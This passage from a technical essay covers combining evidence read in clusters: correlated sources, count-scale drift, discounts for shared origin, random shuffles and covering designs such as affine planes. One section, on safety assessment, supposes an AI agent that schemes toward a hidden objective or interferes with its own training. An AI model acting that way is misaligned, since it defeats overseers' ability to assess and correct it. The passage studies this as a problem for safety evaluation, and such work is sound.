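Liu and colleagues prove that the judge needs to know more than the number of separate groups of evidence. Suppose record 1 shows that valve V12 has seals from batch B, record 2 is a warning about batch B, record 3 shows that valve V20 has seals from batch C, and record 4 is a warning about batch C. The groupings {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {1, 3}, {2, 4} both divide these records into two groups of two. The first puts each valve with the warning that applies to it, so both groups reveal a problem. The second puts the valves in one group and the warnings in the other, so neither group reveals a problem.

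The proof uses a score that sums one contribution from each group, each between −*B* and +*B*. If {1, 2} and {3, 4} each contribute +*B*, and {1, 3} and {2, 4} each contribute −*B*, the first grouping scores +2*B* and the second −2*B*. This is the largest possible gap with two groups per grouping, and a real scoring rule might be much less sensitive to the grouping.

They also derive a limit on how much a wrong grouping can change the score. The error is at most *B*Δ, where *B* is the most one group can add to or subtract from the score, and Δ is the number of groups that appear in either the correct grouping or the one used, but not both. Groups with identical content count as the same. For example, splitting one group into four different ones removes one group and adds four, so Δ is 5. If each group can contribute at most one point either way, this mistake can't change a verdict with a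 margin of more than five points. A judge can use the limit without knowing the correct grouping, provided there is a known upper bound on Δ.

Finding the correct grouping may be impossible from the text alone. Suppose two records both read "pump 3 vibrating, Tuesday night". Two technicians may have heard it independently, or one may have copied the other's note. The records have two roots in the first case and one in the second, so any rule that uses only the text must get one case wrong. Liu and colleagues show that a rule can always recover the roots from the text only if identical text always implies the same roots.

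Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves a similar result and illustrates the danger with more than 20,000 calls to a language model. The model extracted estimates from synthetic documents, and a simple rule combined the estimates as if they were independent. When the number of reports on one source rose from 1 to 32, the combined range contained the true value in 26% of cases, down from 94%. With the number of reports fixed, the problem disappeared as the number of real sources rose to 16.

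Bara also tested a program that looks for duplicates among the reports. Changing how similar the reports looked changed the average number of groups the program found by 1.4, while a fourfold change in the number of real sources changed it by only 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the product panel of Liu and colleagues, two methods that compare wording missed every shared root, while an embedding model found all of them. But the researchers had written those records from templates, and the independent records were about different kinds of tests, which made the task easy for the embedding model.

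### Count-scale drift

Adding up support can be misleading even when every source is independent. In Wu's system, only the sources that support a conclusion affect its total, so support from two sources out of three counts the same as support from two out of six. But four readers considered the conclusion and didn't support it in the second case, compared with one in the first.

Suppose a reader supports a conclusion 90% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, and the conclusion has a prior probability of 20%, or odds of 0.25. Each supporting source multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. Each silent source multiplies them by 0.1/0.8, which is the same as dividing by 8. In general, if *k* of *n* sources support the conclusion,

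odds = prior odds × (α/β)<sup>*k*</sup> × ((1 − α)/(1 − β))<sup>*n* − *k*</sup>

where α is the hit rate and β the false-positive rate. With two supporting sources out of three, the odds are 0.25 × 4.5² / 8 = 0.63, a probability of about 0.39. With two out of six they are 0.25 × 4.5² / 8⁴ = 0.0012, a probability of about 0.001.

Wu calls this *count-scale drift*. A fixed threshold on the number of supporting sources amounts to a probability threshold that falls as the number of sources consulted grows, so the system draws conclusions too readily in cases with a lot of evidence. The drift is faster with better readers, because their failure to find support in a source is stronger evidence against the conclusion. With a hit rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, each source in which the reader finds no support should divide the odds by 19.

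Hand-picked weights add another error. In one of Wu's illustrations, some sources are weak (hit rate 55%, false-positive rate 35%) and others are better (75% and 25%), but each source has a weight of 0.3. At the running system's threshold of 1.0, four weak sources are enough to assert a conclusion and three better ones aren't, even though the four weak sources multiply the odds by about 6 and the three better ones by 27. Wu proposes converting each source's answer into a likelihood ratio, combining the ratios with the prior, and setting the threshold on the resulting probability. Wu derived this method but did not deploy it or compare it with the weighted vote.

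The calculation assumes that every reader considers the conclusion, so that silence is informative; that all readers have the same hit and false-positive rates; and that their answers are independent given the truth. Wu concedes that the running system violates the third assumption, because each reader sees a summary of earlier sources. Wu also warns that the result may not extend to search systems, where a passage that the search didn't return can't be treated as a reader who stayed silent.

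In partitioned reading, the first assumption is the doubtful one. If 17 of the 20 clusters contain nothing about seals, their reviewers won't mention seals, whatever caused the leak. Their silence should leave the odds unchanged, and a judge who divided the odds by 8 for each of those clusters would become nearly certain that the right explanation was wrong. But if the reviewer of the vibration sensors finds no vibration, that is evidence against the pump. The upper-level judge can tell these cases apart only if reviewers who find no sign of a fault also state whether their records would have shown one.

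### Ten papers that share an assumption

Evidence can also be dependent without any copying. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each provide evidence that a new AI agent is not scheming, meaning it isn't pursuing a hidden objective. All ten rely on the same theory of how such agents behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be worthless, even though the researchers applied it as well as possible and reported their results honestly.

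As an example with invented numbers, suppose the probability of scheming starts at 50% and each paper halves the odds. Ten independent papers would bring the probability down to about 0.1%. Now suppose the papers all rely on one theory, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong they are no evidence either way. The probability of scheming is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%, roughly 50 times higher. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would leave it at about 5%.

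Shared assumptions and methods are one of three sources of such correlation in their account. Another is the AI agents that do the research, which may have the same weights and training data and so make the same mistakes. The third is human reviewers, who have biases in common. Some of these connections are obvious, as when two papers use the same technique, but others will be unknown. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new agent learns to interfere with its own training, all the papers that assumed it couldn't fail at the same time.

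Checking the papers in pairs may not reveal the problem, because errors can combine in the same way as the three coins. Suppose each of three papers is wrong half the time, and the number of wrong papers is always odd. The errors in any two papers are then independent, but all three papers are wrong in a quarter of cases, compared with an eighth if all three were independent. Real papers are unlikely to follow such a neat pattern, and it is unclear how often such dependence matters in practice.

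Correlations like these are why Bowkis and colleagues think existing protocols can't recombine the judgements. Debate normally treats a claim as true if all its parts are, but each part of a safety assessment is only probable. Suppose a claim has ten parts and ten perfect debates establish that each is 95% likely. The probability that all ten are true could still be anywhere from 50% to 95%, because none of the debates addressed how the parts are correlated. It is about 60% if the parts are independent, and 95% if they all hold or fail together.

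A protocol could add a debate about how the parts are related, but the judge would then need a reliable way to settle that debate. AISI treats this as an open problem and asks whether oversight methods could be applied to questions of independence. It also notes that some proofs about debate must assume that independent evidence exists.

Partitioning can make the shared assumption harder to see. If the ten papers go to ten reviewers, each sees one paper with a standard assumption and may not mention the assumption in a short report. A reviewer with all ten would probably notice that they share it, but might have no paper that challenges the theory. Putting dependent evidence in one cluster therefore protects against double counting but risks hiding the objection.

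### Counting each root once

The most direct remedy is to group the items by root and give each root one limited contribution. Liu and colleagues propose doing this before the evidence is given to the language model. Their method deletes exact copies within a group but keeps passages that add information, so another copy of the technician's note changes nothing, but a new detail from the technician can still count. In their first test, adding the other 120 words of a document to a 40-word record increased the record's influence by 3 to 30 points. The method guarantees equal treatment of the groups it receives, but someone has to group the items correctly first.

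Labelling the copies and telling the model to count each source once is less reliable. When Liu and colleagues tried this, the effect of copying fell by at least five points in only three of eight combinations of model and dataset.

Even a model that follows the instruction perfectly may give a worse answer. In the test by Shao and colleagues, two sources each produced three reports on a yes-or-no question, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied the correlation between reports from the same source from none to complete. The table shows the correct weight of three agreeing reports from one source, measured in independent reports. The other columns show the average squared distance from the correct probability under three fixed rules.

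| Correlation within a source | Correct weight of three agreeing reports | Error: count every report | Error: count only the first | Error: count the majority once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.019 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |

When several reports share a source, counting only the first is right if the others are copies, but with a correlation of 0.3 it is worse than counting them all. Counting each source's majority view once does better than counting only its first report, unless the reports are completely dependent. For example, an inquiry might have three log entries by one technician, each about a separate inspection. The entries share a source, but each inspection could have turned out differently, so treating them as one entry would discard evidence.

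The researchers then told the models to use only the first report from each source. When the reports were uncorrelated, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their error rose by 0.044. A smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, matched the rule in only 165 cases, but its error fell by 0.014 because its original answers had been poor. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies. An organiser therefore needs to compare answers with and without such an instruction on cases with known outcomes, because whether a model follows it doesn't show whether it helps.

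### Discounts for shared origin

A discount is a compromise between counting everything and counting once. If *k* reports have the same origin and every pair has correlation ρ, they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent reports. Four reports with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.6, and no number of them can be worth more than 2. Eliaz (2026), in *Evidence-Aware Reduction for Forkable Compute*, describes the same limit in terms of variance: the average of many equally correlated estimates never has a variance below ρ times that of a single estimate.

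Wu proposes this discount for sources with a common author or document history, but calls it a heuristic and has neither fitted ρ to data nor tested the rule for choosing the groups. Bara shows that the discount is exact if the errors follow a bell curve and are all equally correlated. For the yes-or-no reports in the table above, the discount gives weights of 1.88 and 1.36 at the two middle levels, compared with the correct 1.70 and 1.27. These weights are 7% to 10% too high, while weights without the discount can be wrong by a factor of three.

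Finding ρ is the harder part. Bara could estimate it because the documents were synthetic and the right answers were known. When the same model read one document repeatedly, its errors had a correlation of 0.72, so by this formula any number of rereadings would be worth less than 1.4 independent readings. Using this estimate made the combined ranges accurate again. Ten papers on a new kind of AI agent have no record of past errors from which to estimate ρ. A single ρ also can't represent dependence that exists only among groups of three or more.

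### Mapping the dependence or rewriting the corpus

A *Bayesian belief network* represents dependence in more detail. It is a diagram in which each claim or piece of evidence is a node with a table of probabilities, and arrows show which nodes influence others. The theory behind the ten papers would be one node with an arrow to each paper, and the network would reproduce the 5% calculated above. Bowkis and colleagues mention that these networks have already been proposed for safety cases, the structured arguments engineers use to show that a system is safe.

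However, someone who can look across clusters has to notice the shared assumption before drawing the arrows. The tables also grow quickly. A yes-or-no node that depends on ten others needs 1,024 probabilities unless the analyst simplifies it. AISI points out that even when the network is complete, exact calculation can take exponential time. A belief network is therefore better suited to the last stage of an inquiry, when a few dozen claims are left, than to 1,000 unread records.

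The compact rewritten corpus that Bowkis and colleagues propose would reduce the number of outputs whose correlations a person has to judge. It could merge ten papers based on one theory into one, so that they would at least no longer look like ten confirmations. But a version that took the theory for granted would still score highly even if the theory were false, because the original conclusions would be easy to predict from it.

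Recording where each finding came from takes less work. In the system that Eliaz describes, each worker returns an estimate with its uncertainty, identifiers for the evidence it used and a history of how the result was produced. By default, the program does not combine two results that list the same piece of evidence. In the leak inquiry, each report could attach "technician's observation, 14 March" to the claim about the pump, and the upper-level judge would see the same label in four reports. The organiser could then choose clusters for the connections they might reveal, because the labels would show when the same evidence appeared more than once.

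Labels record only the dependence that somebody has declared. Eliaz acknowledges that they miss relabelled data and two workers who make the same mistake for the same hidden reason. When nobody can justify a model of the dependence, he advises saying so and not reporting the narrower uncertainty that independence would imply. But if the safety reviewers treated the ten papers as one, the probability of scheming would be 33% instead of 0.1%, and they might never be able to approve anything.

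## Random partitions and how often they bring a decisive set together

Once each finding is labelled with its origin, the organiser can divide the records into clusters at random with less risk of double counting. The chance that a random division puts the decisive records in the same cluster is easy to calculate.

### The chance in one shuffle

Suppose there are *N* items in clusters of exactly *s*, and a jointly decisive set has order *k*. Wherever its first item lands, that cluster has *s* − 1 other places. The second item is equally likely to be in any of the remaining *N* − 1 places, so it joins the first with probability (*s* − 1)/(*N* − 1). If it does, the third joins them with probability (*s* − 2)/(*N* − 2), and so on. The probability of *co-location*, meaning that all *k* items land in the same cluster, is therefore

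P = [(*s* − 1)(*s* − 2) … (*s* − *k* + 1)] / [(*N* − 1)(*N* − 2) … (*N* − *k* + 1)]

A random partition into *m* clusters puts all *k* items of a decisive set in the same cluster with probability roughly 1/*m*<sup>*k* − 1</sup>, because each item after the first has about a 1 in *m* chance of joining the first item's cluster.

If 1,000 records are split at random into 20 clusters of 50, the probability that a given pair lands in the same cluster is 49/999, or 4.9%. For a triple such as the valve records, it is (49 × 48)/(999 × 998), or 0.24%, and for a set of four it is 0.011%, about 1 in 9,000. If the organiser instead assigns each record by rolling a 20-sided die, the probability for *k* records and *m* clusters is exactly 1/*m*<sup>*k* − 1</sup>, but the cluster sizes vary, typically by about seven records either way.

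Copies of an item make a decisive set more likely to land together. If the plant kept ten copies of the supplier's notice, the seal record would have about a 40% chance of landing in the same cluster as at least one of them. *From Geometry to Topology* (2021), which concerns recovering the shape of a dataset from small subsets, uses a similar effect. Its random subsets only have to cover the pairs of points in some approximate version of the data, which may have far fewer points.

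### Repeating the shuffle

If one shuffle separates the decisive records, another may bring them together. When the shuffles are independent, the probability that *R* of them all fail is (1 − P)<sup>*R*</sup>. *Exact Covers via Determinants* (2009) applies the same reasoning to an algorithm that searches for a fixed but unknown solution. To keep the probability of failure below ε, it is enough to repeat the process

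*R* = ln(1/ε) / P

times. For 95% confidence, ln(1/0.05) is about 3, so *R* is about 3/P. The exact formula gives 60 shuffles for one given pair, about 1,270 for one given triple and about 26,900 for one given set of four.

Each repetition requires 20 more lower-level rounds and another reading of every record. At five minutes a record, human staff would need 5,000 hours for 60 repetitions and about 106,000 hours for 1,270. With records of 1,000 tokens, AI reviewers would read 60 million tokens for 60 repetitions and 1.27 billion for 1,270. A serious inquiry could probably afford 60 repetitions with AI reviewers, and might be able to afford 1,270 if the stakes were high enough.

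The upper-level judge has a harder task, because one-page reports from each cluster would add up to 1,200 pages after 60 repetitions and 25,400 after 1,270. Either the reviewers would have to report only connections between records, or the organiser would have to add another layer of summaries, which would lose information. The judge also couldn't treat the number of mentions as support, since every record would have been read 60 times.

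These figures assume that a reviewer who has all the decisive records notices the connection. If reviewers notice it only half the time, independently each time, the number of shuffles needed for a pair rises from 60 to about 120. If every reviewer is the same model and that model can't detect the connection, more shuffles won't help.

### Larger clusters

Larger clusters reduce the number of repetitions quickly. The table gives the number needed for 95% confidence with 1,000 records.

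| Cluster size | Chance for a pair | Chance for a triple | Repetitions for one pair | Repetitions for one triple | Repetitions for every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.24% | 60 | 1,270 | 320 |
| 100 | 9.9% | 0.97% | 29 | 307 | 155 |
| 200 | 19.9% | 4.0% | 14 | 75 | 73 |
| 500 | 49.9% | 24.9% | 5 | 11 | 24 |

Each repetition requires reading every record once, whatever the cluster size. Doubling the cluster size from 50 to 100 records therefore halves the total reading needed to bring a pair together and cuts it to a quarter for a triple.

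But larger clusters give each reviewer more combinations to consider. A cluster of 50 contains 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, and a cluster of 100 contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. With clusters of 50, reaching 95% confidence takes 60 shuffles of 24,500 pairs each, or 1.47 million pairs in total. There are only 499,500 different pairs, so the average pair comes together about three times. That average is nearly the same for larger clusters and for triples. So larger clusters save a lot of work if most of it is reading, and almost none if most of it is checking combinations.

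Larger clusters are also harder for a model to read reliably in one pass. A cluster of 100 records at 1,000 tokens each comes to 100,000 tokens, which is already in the range where Llama 3.1 70B became unreliable. For triples, it would be worth testing how large a cluster a current model can handle before running hundreds of repetitions.

A bigger corpus, by contrast, requires more repetitions. With 10,000 records in clusters of 50, it would take about 610 repetitions to bring one pair together and about 127,000 for one triple, and each repetition would take ten times as long as before.

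### One unknown set or every set

The figure of 60 shuffles applies to any one pair fixed independently of the shuffles, even if the organiser doesn't know which pair it is. After 60 shuffles, about 24,400 of the 499,500 pairs have still never been in the same cluster. This matters little if the inquiry depends on one pair that was in the records all along. If it needs all of ten separate pairs, the chance of success is only about 60%, and reaching 95% takes about 105 shuffles.

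A guarantee about every pair at once is stronger, because it holds even for someone who chooses the pair after seeing all the clusters. It therefore doesn't depend on keeping the shuffles secret. The expected number of pairs that never meet is 499,500 × (1 − P)<sup>*R*</sup>. *Regret vs. Bandwidth Trade-off for Recommendation Systems* (2018) makes the corresponding calculation for randomly chosen subsets. Once the expected number falls below one, some set of partitions must miss no pair, because the average would be at least one if every set missed a pair. For the 1,000 records, this happens at 261 shuffles. Some set of 261 partitions therefore brings every pair together, but a random set of 261 would still miss at least one pair more than half the time.

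*Threshold Progressions in a Variety of Covering and Packing Contexts* (2018) treats the number of missed sets as approximately Poisson, the usual distribution for counts of rare events. If the expected number is μ, the probability of missing none is then about e<sup>−μ</sup>. For a 95% chance of missing none, μ has to be about 0.05, which takes about 320 shuffles. The paper analyses randomly chosen subsets, while the clusters of a partition can't overlap, so the approximation may not carry over exactly. The *union bound*, a cruder method that adds up the probabilities of missing each pair, doesn't rely on this approximation and gives 321.

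*Massively-Parallel Similarity Join, Edge-Isoperimetry, and Distance Correlations on the Hypercube* (2016) uses the union bound to move from one pair to all of them. If each pair among *n* points has at most a 1/*n*³ chance of being missed, and there are at most *n*² pairs, the chance of missing any is at most 1/*n*. With 1,000 records, about 410 shuffles give 99.9% confidence that every pair is covered. This is only about five times as many shuffles as covering one pair takes, because the number of shuffles grows with the logarithm of the number of pairs. Covering every triple would take about 9,300 shuffles.

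Clusters designed to overlap can bring every pair together with far fewer readings than 320 random shuffles require. Random shuffles are more attractive when the organiser would accept a 95% chance of bringing one unknown pair together, or wants to spread out the work and stop as soon as a reviewer finds something.

### What one random partition can guarantee

For some problems, a single random partition is enough to preserve a fixed share of the evidence's value. Computer scientists have studied how to choose the *k* most valuable items from a dataset too large for one machine (here *k* is the number of items to choose, not the order of a set). For example, an editor might want ten documents that together cover the most subjects. The value of a selection is submodular, because a document adds less if the others already cover some of its subjects.

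Mirrokni and Zadimoghaddam (2015), in *Randomized Composable Core-sets for Distributed Submodular Maximization*, analyse a two-stage method. In the first stage, the program sends each item to a random machine. Each machine runs a *greedy* algorithm, which repeatedly adds the item that increases the selection's value most until it has *k* items. In the second stage, one machine collects all these selections and runs the greedy algorithm on them to choose *k* items. If one machine's first-stage selection was better, the program returns that instead. The machines correspond to lower-level rounds and their selections to reports. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026), a survey, still describes splitting the data, selecting greedily, merging the selections and selecting greedily again as a way to handle data too large for one machine.

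A *core-set* is a small selection that can stand in for a whole dataset. Core-sets are *composable* if combining those from separate parts of the data gives a good stand-in for all of it. Indyk, Mahabadi and colleagues (2014), in *Composable core-sets for diversity and coverage maximization*, showed that small composable core-sets don't exist for the problem of covering as many subjects as possible when the data can be partitioned arbitrarily. In the worst case, no method can guarantee more than a share of the value of order (log *k*)/√*k*, even if the size of each core-set can grow as a fixed power of *k*. This share approaches zero as *k* grows.

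Mirrokni and Zadimoghaddam prove that, with random clusters, the greedy selections together contain *k* items worth, on average, at least a third of the best possible value. The second stage may not find those items, so their guarantee for the final result is lower, at 27%. In *The Power of Randomization*, Barbosa, Ene and colleagues (2015) raise it to 31.6% for essentially the same procedure. They also show that the guarantee falls to the order of 1/√*k* or 1/*m*, whichever is larger, when the partition is arbitrary. These are all worst-case figures, and in their experiments the random version always came close to what one machine could achieve with all the data.

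### Why the proof works

Let *B* be the value of the best single report. Suppose a record *x* belongs to the best possible selection, but its reviewer leaves it out of their report. That report already covers part of the value of *x*, and the rest is what *x* would still have added to it.

The first part is small because greedy selection takes the largest gains first. A record it rejects would have added no more than the chosen records added on average, and that average is at most *B*/*k*. Greedy selection can leave out at most *k* records of the best selection, so these losses total at most *B*.

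The second part depends on the random assignment. A report can overlap with the whole best selection by no more than the report's own value. A hostile organiser could send each record of the best selection to the reviewer whose report overlaps with it most, so that every reviewer rejects it as redundant. In a random partition, *x* goes to any one of the *m* reviewers with probability 1/*m*, and a report that leaves out *x* is the same as it would have been without *x*. The expected overlap is therefore at most the average value of a report, which can't exceed *B*. Together, on average,

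value of the surviving records ≥ best value − 2*B*

If *B* is at least a third of the best value, one report alone is good enough. Otherwise, the survivors are worth more than a third of the best value.

The argument works only for a reviewer whose report doesn't change when someone removes a record the report left out. The greedy algorithm has this property only if it breaks ties in a fixed order, and without such a rule it has no guarantee for some coverage problems. A person or a language model writing a summary probably lacks this property, since an irrelevant record can change what seems worth mentioning. The theorem therefore applies to mechanical selection with a known value function and is at most suggestive for written reports.

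### Sending items to several machines

A reviewer who can't see the other reports will sometimes waste space even when there is no synergy. To adapt one of Mirrokni and Zadimoghaddam's examples, suppose the judge wants the ten records that together list the most faults. One overview lists 100 faults, and nine other records list nine further faults each, so the best selection covers 181. The corpus also has a great many copies of ten partial records, each listing a different ten of the overview's faults. A reviewer without the overview will choose the ten partial records, because each adds ten faults and the nine other records add only nine each. The final selection then covers about 100 faults, or 55% of the best total.

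As *k* grows, the share in this example falls towards a half. Sending each record to several random machines doesn't prevent this if reports are limited to *k* records. If each report can instead have about 3.8*k* records and each record goes to *C* random machines, the guarantee for the combined reports rises to about 58.5%, and a more elaborate second stage gives a final result of at least 54.5%.

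Sending a record to several machines makes its survival more predictable. If a record has a 15% chance of being chosen on a random machine, and 20 machines receive it, the chance that none of them chooses it is about 4%, compared with 85% for one machine. But the proof requires at least 12*C*<sup>6</sup> × 3.8*k* machines, which is more than 29,000 even for *C* = 2 and *k* = 10, so the theorem can't justify reading each record twice in an inquiry with 20 clusters.

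Randomness helps less when reports are shorter than the final selection. Suppose the judge wants 100 records and each report can contain only four. In an arbitrary partition, all 100 might be in one cluster, and only four would survive. With random clusters, Mirrokni and Zadimoghaddam prove that the best guarantee is of order √(4/100), or about 20% ignoring a constant factor. The guarantee can't be higher because some records that look unique in their cluster have copies in others, and they take up space in the reports that could have gone to truly unique records.

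### Why the guarantee fails for synergy

The third holds only if returns diminish. Two records *x* and *y* that are worth 0 separately and 1 together, like the two coins, violate this condition. The proof uses the fact that, with diminishing returns, removing a record lowers the value by no more than adding it raised the value. Adding *x* first raises the value by 0, so removing it after *y* is added should not lower the value, but it lowers the value from 1 to 0.

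The method can drop both records even if the shuffle puts them in the same cluster. Greedy selection considers one record at a time, and each of the two starts with a gain of 0. Any record with a gain of 0.01 goes in first, and the report may be full before either is chosen. The valve records each add 0.8 percentage points alone, but 50 records that each add one point to something would still keep all three out. Reviewers of random clusters therefore have to look for combinations, because ranking records one by one can discard a decisive set even when the shuffle has put it in one cluster.

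Another of Mirrokni and Zadimoghaddam's constructions resembles the leak case. The *k* best records divide all the subjects without overlap, and every other record covers the same number of subjects, chosen at random. A reviewer can't distinguish one of the best records from an ordinary one unless another of the best is in the same cluster, which is rare. If reports can include only a small fraction of each cluster, nearly all of the best records are lost. The final selection can still be worth about 63% of the best possible one, because *k* ordinary records together cover about 63% of the subjects. With diminishing returns, ordinary records are good enough substitutes, but no other records in the plant could replace the three about the valve.

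Synergy between items makes selection hard even when one machine has all the data. *Constrained Monotone Function Maximization and the Supermodular Degree* (Feldman and Izsak, 2014) gives an example in which an algorithm must choose half of the items, and only one selection of that size is worth 1, while the rest are worth 0. Each failed attempt rules out only the selection tried. With 20 items there are 184,756 possible selections, and with 1,000 items a search is infeasible.

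They measure how far a problem is from diminishing returns by its *supermodular degree*, *d*, the largest number of other items that can increase any one item's gain. It is 0 for a submodular function, 1 for the pair of coins and 2 for the three valve records. For choosing at most *k* items, their greedy algorithm guarantees a share of

1 − e<sup>−1/(*d* + 1)</sup>

of the best value. This is 63% for *d* = 0, 39% for *d* = 1 and 28% for *d* = 2, and the running time grows exponentially with *d*. *Capturing Complementarity in Set Functions by Going Beyond Submodularity/Subadditivity* (2018) extends the same formula to a broader class of problems and proves that no method can do much better.

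A 28% guarantee for triples would be useful, but the algorithm needs a way to look up, for any item, which others could increase its gain. In the leak inquiry, someone would have to specify that the seal record belongs with the supplier's notice and the sensor reading, and an organiser who knew that could put all three in one cluster.

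## Overlapping clusters that guarantee every pair or triple is read together

Random shuffles put some pairs in the same cluster many times and others never. Planning the clusters can cover every pair with much less reading. Mathematicians call such a plan a *covering design*, a collection of clusters of size *s* in which every set of *k* items lies inside at least one cluster. Each item belongs to several clusters, so the design is a kind of overlapping cover.

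### The least reading that could be enough

The seal record must be read together with each of the 999 other records, and each round of 50 pairs it with 49 of them. Since 999/49 is about 20.4, reviewers must read it at least 21 times. The same is true of all 1,000 records, so a design that covers every pair needs at least 21,000 readings, or 420 rounds.

For triples, start with two records, say the seal record and the supplier's notice. Together they have to meet 998 others, 48 at a time, so they must share at least 21 clusters. The seal record has 999 possible partners, each of which must share 21 clusters with it, and a cluster has room for 49 partners. The seal record therefore needs at least 999 × 21/49 readings, which rounds up to 429, and the whole corpus needs 8,580 rounds. Repeating this argument for larger sets gives the *Schönheim bound*:

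rounds ≥ ⌈(*N*/*s*) ⌈((*N* − 1)/(*s* − 1)) … ⌈(*N* − *k* + 1)/(*s* − *k* + 1)⌉ … ⌉⌉

*N* is the number of items, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For sets of four, the formula gives 9,338 readings per record and 186,760 rounds. Each extra item in the decisive set multiplies the amount of reading by about *N*/*s*, or 20 here. At 1,000 tokens a record, AI reviewers would have to read at least 21 million tokens to cover every pair, 429 million for every triple and 9.3 billion for every set of four.

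Designs that meet the bound don't always exist. In *New constructions for covering designs*, Gordon, Kuperberg and Patashnik (1995) collected the smallest designs they could find for up to 32 items. For pairs, most were provably the smallest possible, and the worst was at most 1.12 times the minimum size. That figure rose to 1.89 for sets of four and 3.72 for sets of eight.

### Reading every two groups together

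The simplest way to cover every pair is to divide the corpus into groups half the size of a cluster and combine every two groups into a cluster. With 40 groups of 25 records, this makes 40 × 39/2 = 780 clusters, and reviewers read each record 39 times, once with each of the other groups. This is nearly twice the minimum, because two records in the same group are read together 39 times when once is enough.

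*Designing Good MapReduce Algorithms* (Ullman, 2012) describes how students at Stanford used this method to look for harmful interactions between 6,500 drugs. Each drug had a record, averaging about a megabyte, of the medical histories of patients who had taken it. The students first planned to compare every pair separately, but this meant sending out 6,499 copies of each record, which made the job too big to run. They then divided the drugs into 65 groups of 100 and compared two groups at a time. This needed only 64 copies of each record, and the job finished easily.

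The same idea works for triples but requires much more reading. An organiser can divide the 1,000 records into 63 groups of at most 16 and read every combination of three groups together. That takes 39,711 rounds and 1,891 readings of each record, over four times the lower bound.

### The affine plane

A better design for pairs comes from geometry. For example, 25 records can be arranged in a five-by-five square, numbered from 1 to 25 along the rows. One partition uses the rows as its clusters and another uses the columns. The other four use diagonals that move one, two, three and four columns to the right, respectively, for each row down, wrapping round at the edge. The table shows which records share a cluster with record 1 in each partition.

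| Partition | Cluster containing record 1 |
|---|---|
| Rows | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Columns | 1, 6, 11, 16, 21 |
| One column per step | 1, 7, 13, 19, 25 |
| Two columns per step | 1, 8, 15, 17, 24 |
| Three columns per step | 1, 9, 12, 20, 23 |
| Four columns per step | 1, 10, 14, 18, 22 |

Every other record appears with record 1 exactly once. Record 14, for example, is two rows below record 1 and three columns to the right. The two share a diagonal if it moves three columns to the right over two rows, counting round the edge. A diagonal that moves four columns per row does this, since 2 × 4 = 8, which is 3 more than 5. No other step from 0 to 4 works. For any two records in different rows, there is exactly one such step because 5 is prime. In a square of side 4, no whole-number step moves one column to the right over two rows, so some pairs would never meet. Planes also exist when the side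 is a power of a prime, such as 4 or 9, but building them requires a different arithmetic.

This design, called an *affine plane*, requires the fewest possible readings of each record. Each record has to be read with 24 others, four at a time, which takes at least six readings, one in each of the design's six partitions.

The organiser can apply the design to a larger corpus by putting a group of records in each place of the square. With 40 records in each of the 25 places, the design covers all 1,000 records in 30 clusters of 200. If clusters can hold at most 50 records, the organiser can use a square of side 23, which has 529 places. Putting up to two records in each place makes clusters of up to 46 and requires 24 partitions and 552 rounds. This square also has room for 58 more records that turn up during the inquiry.

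Since the design consists of complete partitions, the organiser can run one at a time and stop when a reviewer finds the answer, as with random shuffles. After 12 of the 24 partitions, about half of all pairs have been read together.

The same geometry covers triples in three dimensions. The organiser puts eight records in each of the 125 places of a 5 × 5 × 5 cube and uses flat slices as clusters. Each slice contains 25 places, or 200 records, and any three places lie in at least one slice. This takes 155 rounds and 31 readings per record, exactly the Schönheim bound for clusters of that size. Random shuffles would need 75 readings per record for a 95% chance of bringing a given triple together, and about 540 for the same chance of covering every triple.

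When no geometric design fits, a computer can build the clusters greedily by repeatedly adding the one that contains the most pairs or triples not yet covered. *Asymptotically optimal covering designs* proves that, with this method and a fixed cluster size, the average number of clusters containing each pair or triple approaches the ideal of one as the number of items grows. But the version of this method that Gordon and colleagues used lists every possible cluster, which isn't feasible for clusters of 50 from 1,000 records.

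### Designed and random coverage compared

The table gives the number of times reviewers read each of the 1,000 records. The last two columns are for random partitions.

| Cluster size | Lower bound for every pair | Every two groups | Affine plane | Random: 95% chance for one given pair | Random: 95% chance for every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21 | 39 | 24 | 60 | 320 |
| 100 | 11 | 19 | 12 | 29 | 155 |
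| 200 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 14 | 73 |
| 500 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 24 |

With clusters of 50, the affine plane guarantees that every pair is read together, and it takes less than half the reading that random partitions need to give any one pair a 95% chance. With only 24 random shuffles, a given pair would have a 70% chance. Random shuffling is easier to arrange, but a short program can produce either plan, so convenience isn't much of a reason to prefer shuffling.

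A plan that guarantees every pair is read together covers few triples. The affine plane with clusters of up to 46 covers about 4% of them. Any two of the three valve records would still be read together, so three reviewers would each have some reason to mention the right explanation, and the upper-level judge might combine their reports. The plan would not help with the three coins.

### Replication and cluster size

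The drug project ran on MapReduce, a system that spreads a computation over many machines. MapReduce sends copies of each input to *reducers*. Each reducer corresponds to a lower-level round and works only on the inputs it receives. In *Upper and Lower Bounds on the Cost of a Map-Reduce Computation*, Afrati, Das Sarma and colleagues (2012) studied how the *replication rate*, the average number of copies of each input, depends on reducer size.

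Their lower bound comes from counting. Suppose a problem has *N* inputs and *O* outputs, each of which needs certain inputs in the same place, and a reducer with *s* inputs can produce at most *g*(*s*) outputs. Provided *g*(*s*)/*s* increases with *s*, the replication rate is at least

*r* ≥ *s* *O* / (*g*(*s*) *N*)

If every pair matters, *O* is *N*(*N* − 1)/2 and *g*(*s*) is *s*(*s* − 1)/2, so the bound becomes (*N* − 1)/(*s* − 1), which is 20.4, as before.

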